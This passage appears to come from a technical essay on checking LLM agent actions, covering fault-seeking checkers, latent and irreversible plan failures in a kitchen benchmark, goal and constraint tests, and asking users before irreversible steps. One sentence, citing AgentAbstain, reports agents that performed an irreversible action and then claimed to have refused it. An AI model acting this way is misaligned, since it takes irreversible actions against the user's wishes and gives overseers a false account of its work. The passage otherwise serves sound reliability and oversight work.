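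Looking for faults added 5.6 points when the model listed the possible faults in advance, and almost nothing when it didn't. A model that lists them as it goes may include only those that are easy to dismiss. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because BLACKSWAN's main result without thinking had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs.

The weakest version in the table was still almost 25 points better than ReAct without a check, so direction explains a fairly small part of BLACKSWAN's total gain of about 34 points. The rest must come from features that all four versions share, such as probing before every write, or from the prompts.

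The two approaches are also less opposed than their descriptions suggest. ACCORD's grounding agent may reject an action only if it finds conflicting evidence, and BLACKSWAN lets an action run if its suspicions remain unresolved. But in practice, BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked and ACCORD rejected 8.4%. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failed tasks, the grounding agent never looked in the app where the fault was, compared with 11.3% for BLACKSWAN.

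Builders can apply this by having the model write down specific suspicions before it looks anything up, then requiring a verdict on each. The model will still omit some required changes. Omissions were the most common error for every system, and BLACKSWAN left about 16 required changes undone per 100 tasks.

### Plans that fail later

In the dinner example, evidence of the mistake existed before the agent acted. Other mistakes come from the plan itself. A robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks it, and then slices lettuce for a salad on the same unwashed board. Each step is possible, but the salad may make someone ill.

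*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls this a latent failure because it violates no precondition and produces no error message when it happens. It is also irreversible, since no later step makes the lettuce safe for a salad. Forgetting to salt a soup is latent but reversible, because the cook can add salt later.

One benchmark has 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. A model receives the kitchen's rules and writes a whole plan. A program then checks the preconditions of each step and tracks hidden changes, such as contamination that spreads by contact. After the last step, the program checks for remaining hazards, such as contaminated food or a stove that is still on.

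| Model | Plans with no failure | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with an irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 36% |

Many plans had both kinds of failure, so the number of bad plans a precondition check would pass has to be calculated from the table's first two columns. Of GPT-5.4's 100 plans, 26 had no immediate failure and 13 had no failure at all. The other 13 of those 26 had a latent failure, so half of the plans that would have passed a precondition check were bad. The share was also half for Gemini 3 Flash.

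A correction loop can make almost all actions executable while making the results worse. When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and the simulator reported each result, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The share of error-free plans was 10%, compared with 13% without feedback. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback doesn't reveal latent failures, and that the extra actions needed to correct mistakes create more chances for contamination.

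### What simulating consequences achieved

Lu and colleagues also tested a prompt that tells the model to simulate each step before writing it down. The model has to work out the current state, check the preconditions, predict the effects and look for hazards, then revise the step if it finds a problem. This method uses no checker or environment.

With this prompt, GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%, and its latent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.34 per plan. Claude Opus 4.6's latent failures fell by 72% and its irreversible ones by 75%.

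These two results overstate the prompt's effect because both models also reasoned more when given the prompt. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort without the prompt and at high effort with it, and Claude had extended thinking only with the prompt. The other four models ran at the same settings with and without the prompt, and their latent failures fell by only 16% to 26%.

The prompt also named some of the hazards the benchmark tests for, including the unwashed cutting board. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, telling the model to track the state cut immediate failures by 61% but didn't reduce latent ones. Telling it to look for hazards halved latent failures. Tracking the state isn't enough if the model can't identify which states are dangerous, and the same is true of a checker.

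### Goals, effects and constraints

To catch these errors, a checker has to test more than φ. Suppose a plan's actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ take the environment from state *s*₀ to *s*ₙ. The plan should pass only if

$$H(a_t, s_{t-1}) = \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ C(s_t) \ \text{ for every } t, \quad \text{and} \quad G(s_n)$$

The first condition is the precondition check. *C* is a constraint that must hold in every state along the way, and *G* is a test for the goal.

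The constraint *C* could be that no food for the salad is ever contaminated. The rules then need to include contamination as an effect. Slicing raw chicken contaminates the board, and the board contaminates anything sliced on it afterwards. The checker has to run the plan in its rule model before the robot starts, because checking the real kitchen at the end could not prevent the lettuce from being contaminated. If the agent plans only one step ahead, the builder can instead replace the constraint with a precondition that the board must be clean before the robot slices anything people will eat raw.

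A goal test catches omissions that can't be seen in any single step, such as a half-finished task. It should also check conditions the user takes for granted, such as the stove being off at the end. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes making the goal a precondition of the final tool call, so that a payment tool, for example, can't settle a contract until a program has confirmed that the work meets the agreed goal.

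Goal tests can be wrong too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of simulated robot benchmarks, groups the defects into three kinds: the test measures the wrong quantity, checks too few or too many conditions, or reports a result too early. A builder can detect tests that are too strict by checking whether a known correct solution passes.

Comparing an action's predicted effects with its actual result can help catch errors partway through a plan. *ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, so that a program can check the result of a call before the agent relies on it. The postcondition must be specific. In an example from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, an agent records an invoice. Checking only that the record exists would accept a half-written one, so the test also compares the invoice number and amount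 with those in the call.

That test would still accept a wrong amount if the agent had put it in the call. The dinner requests would also pass, since all three guests received the request the agent meant to send. An effect check shows that an action did what the agent intended, so a separate check must compare that intention with the user's request and the relevant records. BLACKSWAN attempts this comparison but relies on a language model's judgment.

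### Asking before an irreversible action

When no program can determine whether an action is right, the remaining safeguard is to ask the user before the agent does anything irreversible. The harness has to enforce this, since *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused it.

The harness first needs to know which actions are irreversible, and this is hard to determine. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for fully undoing an action: the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent message fails the third requirement. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later edits.

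Researchers sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from harmless reads to actions such as sending content to outsiders. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original draft. The classes also didn't reduce the number of approval requests. On 1,209 recorded harmless runs, their rule would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a rule that requires approval before every write. That is about 1.6 requests per run, and people who get that many may stop reading them.

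Asking the user a question is easy to justify when the request is ambiguous. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched her name. When the search showed one reservation but reported a total of two, 36 older models went ahead in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when it listed both. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models never went ahead in either case.

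But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of a second, these three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Even a careful model can't notice a second record if its tools don't reveal it. The harness should therefore return every match, or at least the number of matches. The checker can then require exactly one match before the agent acts, and otherwise have the agent ask the user.

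The question should include the facts that could change the user's mind. For the dinner bill, once a probe has found the cancellation, it could be:

```
Ready to send: payment requests for $40 each to Ana and Ben.
Left out: Carl, who cancelled by message at 4 pm.
Can this be undone? Only partly. They may already have seen the requests.
Send them?
```
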